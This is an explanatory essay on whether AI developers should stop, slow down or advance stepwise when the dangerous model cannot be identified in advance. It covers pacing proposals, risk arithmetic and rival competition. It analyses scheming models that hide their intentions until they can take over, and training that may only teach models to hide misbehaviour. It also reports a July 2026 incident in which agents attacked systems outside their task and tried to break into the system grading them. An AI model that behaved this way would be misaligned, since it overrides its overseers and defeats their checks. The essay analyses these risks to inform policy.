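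## If the dangerous model cannot be named, should developers stop, slow down or go step by step?

No measure available today can separate the last safe model from the first dangerous one before developers build them. Some people conclude that developers should stop, others that they should slow down, and others that they should continue in small steps and learn from each one. The lack of a measure can't justify all three policies by itself, so each must also depend on other beliefs about how failures happen, what would be lost by delaying, or what competitors would do.

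In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, names three things that keep AI development safe: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. If risk evaluation is too weak to identify the dangerous model, the other two have to make up for it.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would stop

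In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period they call Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and one they call After, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Engineers have to do all their testing Before, but their methods must work on the first try After, because nobody would survive to correct a failure. Since nobody can tell which step is the last safe one, they want developers to stop pushing the frontier.

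They compare the problem to choosing a dictator. To find out whether a co-worker named Bob would make a good one, someone could first let him play dictator of a small town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still deny him the real job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to try. But a stronger AI that has built a real escape route and understands it in detail is in a different position. To know whether the training would carry over, researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and they couldn't test that theory in advance.

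Their second comparison is with Newton's laws. Suppose aliens had promised humanity great wealth if it made a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light, and destruction if it failed. Scientists who knew only Newton's laws would have made thousands of successful predictions and found only a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. They would have failed to make the delivery, because the laws break down at such speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator could have recognized this in time.

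The example shows that even a long-successful theory may fail in new conditions. It doesn't show how often that happens, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose a theory they knew had failed. Newton's laws also worked in new conditions when engineers used them to send the first astronauts to the Moon.

### Does gradual progress remove the gap?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, replies in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the shift from weak to superhuman AI is gradual because models gain different skills at different times. He adds that people become better defended as they use stronger AI themselves. Barak imagines many generations of Bob, who start as interns, become managers and perhaps run a town before anyone puts them in charge of a country. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while making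 mistakes at everything else.

Barak therefore expects increasingly large failures. He accepts that people might explain them away and still end in disaster, but in that case humanity would have missed many chances to prevent it.

A commenter under Barak's review answers that even on a smooth path, a method developed where people can observe failures and learn from them must still work where "failure kills the observer". Another commenter adds that the most dangerous models may be impossible to study. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions once they score 180 on the ECI scale, and can take over once they score 200. Researchers could then study only the scheming models below 180, which hide badly enough to get caught. Methods developed on those models would have to keep working for another 20 points, or about 17 months at 14 points a year.

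Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over and also wait for a later generation to do it. But he agrees that AI systems could cause damage on the scale of extinction if they were built into all of society's infrastructure and turned malicious together. Both sides accept that lessons from weaker models must carry over to stronger ones. They disagree about how likely that is, and about whether a model with bad intentions would reveal them early.

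### How close does the threshold have to be?

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap, not knowing where it lies isn't enough to justify stopping. Nobody knew in 2019 either, so the same reasoning would have ended AI research then. Barak recounts an analogy from their book in which people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The next step has a 0.1% chance of being fatal if the top is equally likely to be any of the next 1,000 rungs, and a 20% chance if it is equally likely to be any of the next five. The case for stopping depends on a rough estimate of how close the top is, and recent evidence of faster AI research strengthens it by suggesting that the top is closer.

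The choice also depends on what happens once AI becomes superhuman. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's central thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Some people think a much weaker claim would be enough. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records an argument between a critic and the philosopher William MacAskill. The critic says it is hard to be more than 90% confident in a whole set of reassuring assumptions, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answers that the book doesn't argue from a 10% risk, and that he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks a worldwide ban is the only practical way to lower it.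 A 10% risk would justify very expensive precautions, but anyone who wants developers to stop still has to show that stopping lowers the risk more than the alternatives do.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive recommends slowing down for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

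Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can act, deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. Amodei believes that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

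The essay's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the November sequel, Amodei still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large.

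Slowing down doesn't require knowing where the danger threshold is. If developers delay every advance by a year, researchers get an extra year before reaching the threshold, wherever it is, provided it is still ahead. But the delay helps only through the safety work done in that time, and as Gan noted, no one has measured the effect of that work.

That makes Amodei's optimism hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that good practice can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making them that small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a delay of one or two years would help but wouldn't be enough.

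Developers also have to start slowing down early enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans under which a company halts only when auditors reject its argument that a particular model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. The problem is worse if the developer doesn't know where the threshold is. In the earlier example with a threshold near 200, a developer that waited until 186 to slow down would have about an 18% chance of having already passed it, compared with about 2% at 170.

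### How much time would pacing buy?

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing is popular partly because the idea is vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing how fast AI develops, but says nobody has settled what this would mean in practice.

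Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to cap the share of computing power a company spends on making its models more capable. The rest would go to customers and safety research, and auditors would check the figures. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work, has estimated how much delay each measure would cause.

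| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by 6 weeks while research continues | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability | About 1 year |

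The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from people who want a pause. But even if the waiting periods gained twice as much time as estimated, they would fall well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Only the cap comes close, and Larsen and Dean think the year it would provide is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They would use that year to negotiate a more lasting agreement. Like a limit on pretraining loss, most of these measures would also leave something unused that could speed up progress once they ended.

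Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition between companies makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. That conflict of interest is a good reason to let governments or independent evaluators set the pace, but it doesn't affect whether a slower pace would be safer.

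### Do small steps lower the risk or only spread it out?

Developers who want to continue argue that they test each small step and use what they learn before taking the next. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on how the danger grows with the size of the step.

Suppose one large advance has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a developer could make the same advance in ten small steps. If the danger is proportional to the size of the step, each small step has a 1% chance and the total is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, so the small steps spread the risk out but hardly reduce it. If the danger grows with the square of the size, each small step has a 0.1% chance and the total is only about 1%. The danger could grow this way if a large advance defeats several safeguards at once, while a small one defeats at most one and leaves time to repair it.

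If the danger begins at a fixed threshold, small steps help only if something gives a warning just before developers cross it. Suppose models begin to cause visible trouble 5 points below the threshold. With six releases a year, each 2.33 points better than the last, at least two models will fall within the warning range. With one release a year, 14 points better than the last, there is a 36% chance that any model will. If each model in the range has a 50% chance of revealing the trouble, developers get a warning at least 75% of the time with small steps and 18% with large ones.

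Small steps therefore make sense as long as the warnings come and developers act on them. In the example, the warning range lasts about four months, so a developer that needed six months to understand the problem would cross the threshold before it did. If models in that range hide their intentions, the chance of a warning drops towards zero, however small the steps are.

One commenter under Barak's review suggests that developers should move on only once today's models almost never fail in ways developers are already supposed to control, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. Each step would then depend on something people can measure now, though meeting this standard wouldn't prove that the next model was safe. Companies don't currently meet it.

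### Can a tiny chance of ruin forbid a release?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a reckless taxi driver. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), a drawbridge starts to rise and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse. A company that releases a powerful model offers much larger benefits than five minutes, but it puts about eight billion people at risk without asking them.

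A simple calculation shows how small the risk would have to be. If a release has a probability p of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is

expected deaths = p × 8,000,000,000

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one product. Häggström doesn't treat this result as a strict prohibition, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He wouldn't object to a chance of one in 10^30, since crossing a street is probably more likely to set off a global disaster. The acceptable level lies somewhere between these two figures.

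The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, and thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not die out within 35 releases, which would take less than six years at six releases a year.

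Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, which many experts dispute. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. This demand is reasonable because developers are imposing the risk on other people. He acknowledges that giving every person a veto would make any large engineering project impossible, so he asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters instead.

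### What a delay costs

The expected number of deaths from a release is of little use without an estimate for the alternative. A company that holds a model back can usually release it later with better safeguards, so it helps to compare what people lose by waiting with how much risk the wait removes.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. That is 0.075% of the world's eight billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 0.75 points.

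At a total risk of 5%, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even in the extreme case if it removed more than 15% of that risk. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, it would have to remove a fifth of the risk in the moderate case, and no delay could be worthwhile in the extreme case. These calculations leave out future generations and every benefit except longer lives. They also depend on disputed estimates of risk, but they show that a one-year delay can be worthwhile at risks far below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

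Beth Barnes, who founded METR, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. Häggström quotes Barnes in *The situation we are in* as saying that getting the benefits a little sooner is worth little compared with the risk of an irreversible mistake.

A delay would do much more harm if it never ended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI now depends on huge investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is very unlikely because people would hardly forget such a valuable technology. Grace also thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little.

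Suppose a pause would remove 5 percentage points of extinction risk, and that losing superintelligence forever would be a fifth as bad as extinction. The pause would then be worthwhile unless its chance of becoming permanent was above 25%. wolajacy's evidence better supports a long interruption than a permanent one, because computer chips would keep improving and later investors could start again. But someone who thinks losing superintelligence would be nearly as bad as extinction should refuse this pause if it had even a 6% chance of becoming permanent.

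### What rivals do

Suppose the first company to pass the danger threshold has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless. The careful company is ahead, and a year of extra safety work would reduce its risk from 5% to 4%. If it waits and a careless rival overtakes it, the risk becomes 10%. Waiting lowers the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 17%. If the extra year reduced the careful company's risk to 2%, that limit would rise to about 38%.

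Amodei and Lifland both worry about losing the lead to China but draw different conclusions. Amodei would slow down only as much as America's lead allows, and would try to protect that lead by restricting chip exports. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the years of work required, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious about a deal. If China clearly meant to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

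A pause in America might also slow its rivals. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal, and weaker methods to steal. This effect would shrink as Chinese companies relied more on their own research, and nobody knows how large it would be now. An agreement that inspectors could verify would much more reliably reduce the chance of America losing its lead.

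### Defences that work whichever model fails

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of AI risk and prefer to make society more resilient. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email could be used for advertising or fraud, so they consider a filter that protects the recipient a better defence. They also worry that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies would make society depend on those companies never failing.

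This policy is the best suited to not knowing which model is dangerous, because repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups reduce the harm from every model, including stolen ones and those with published weights. These measures lower both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.

Resilience helps less against loss of control. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but a society can't recover from an AI that has permanently taken power. People also can't prepare a defence against a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tools, so resilience works better if AI advances more slowly. Anthropic gave defenders some of that time by giving them Claude Mythos Preview first.

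### Will smaller accidents give warning?

The incident of July 2026 is the best test so far of Barak's expectation that smaller failures will come first. During an internal test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. According to Amodei, they acted like a fanatically devoted collective. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar tendencies might be able to take over computers across the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

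The incident influenced policy. After it, Amodei called for slowing down and Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators the same kind of access. The White House later recommended similar steps in an accord with the industry and arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions had several causes, including the faster pace of research, but they support Barak's argument, since a failure that killed nobody led competitors to agree in public.

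The warning was less useful in other ways. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, so even a company with direct access to the evidence didn't prevent it. The agents also didn't keep their actions secret for long. Their behaviour shows that present models can cause harm nobody intended, but not that a more patient model would reveal itself in the same way. If developers respond by training models until the bad behaviour disappears from tests, they may remove its cause or only teach the models to hide the behaviour.

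A near miss is most useful if people change what they do before the next one. Most of the changes since July help outsiders see what companies are doing, but few slow the companies down. The shorter of Amodei's two periods ends in March 2027. At the start of December, Anthropic's waiting period for new models was a 14-day experiment, and the law that Amodei wanted was still an outline.
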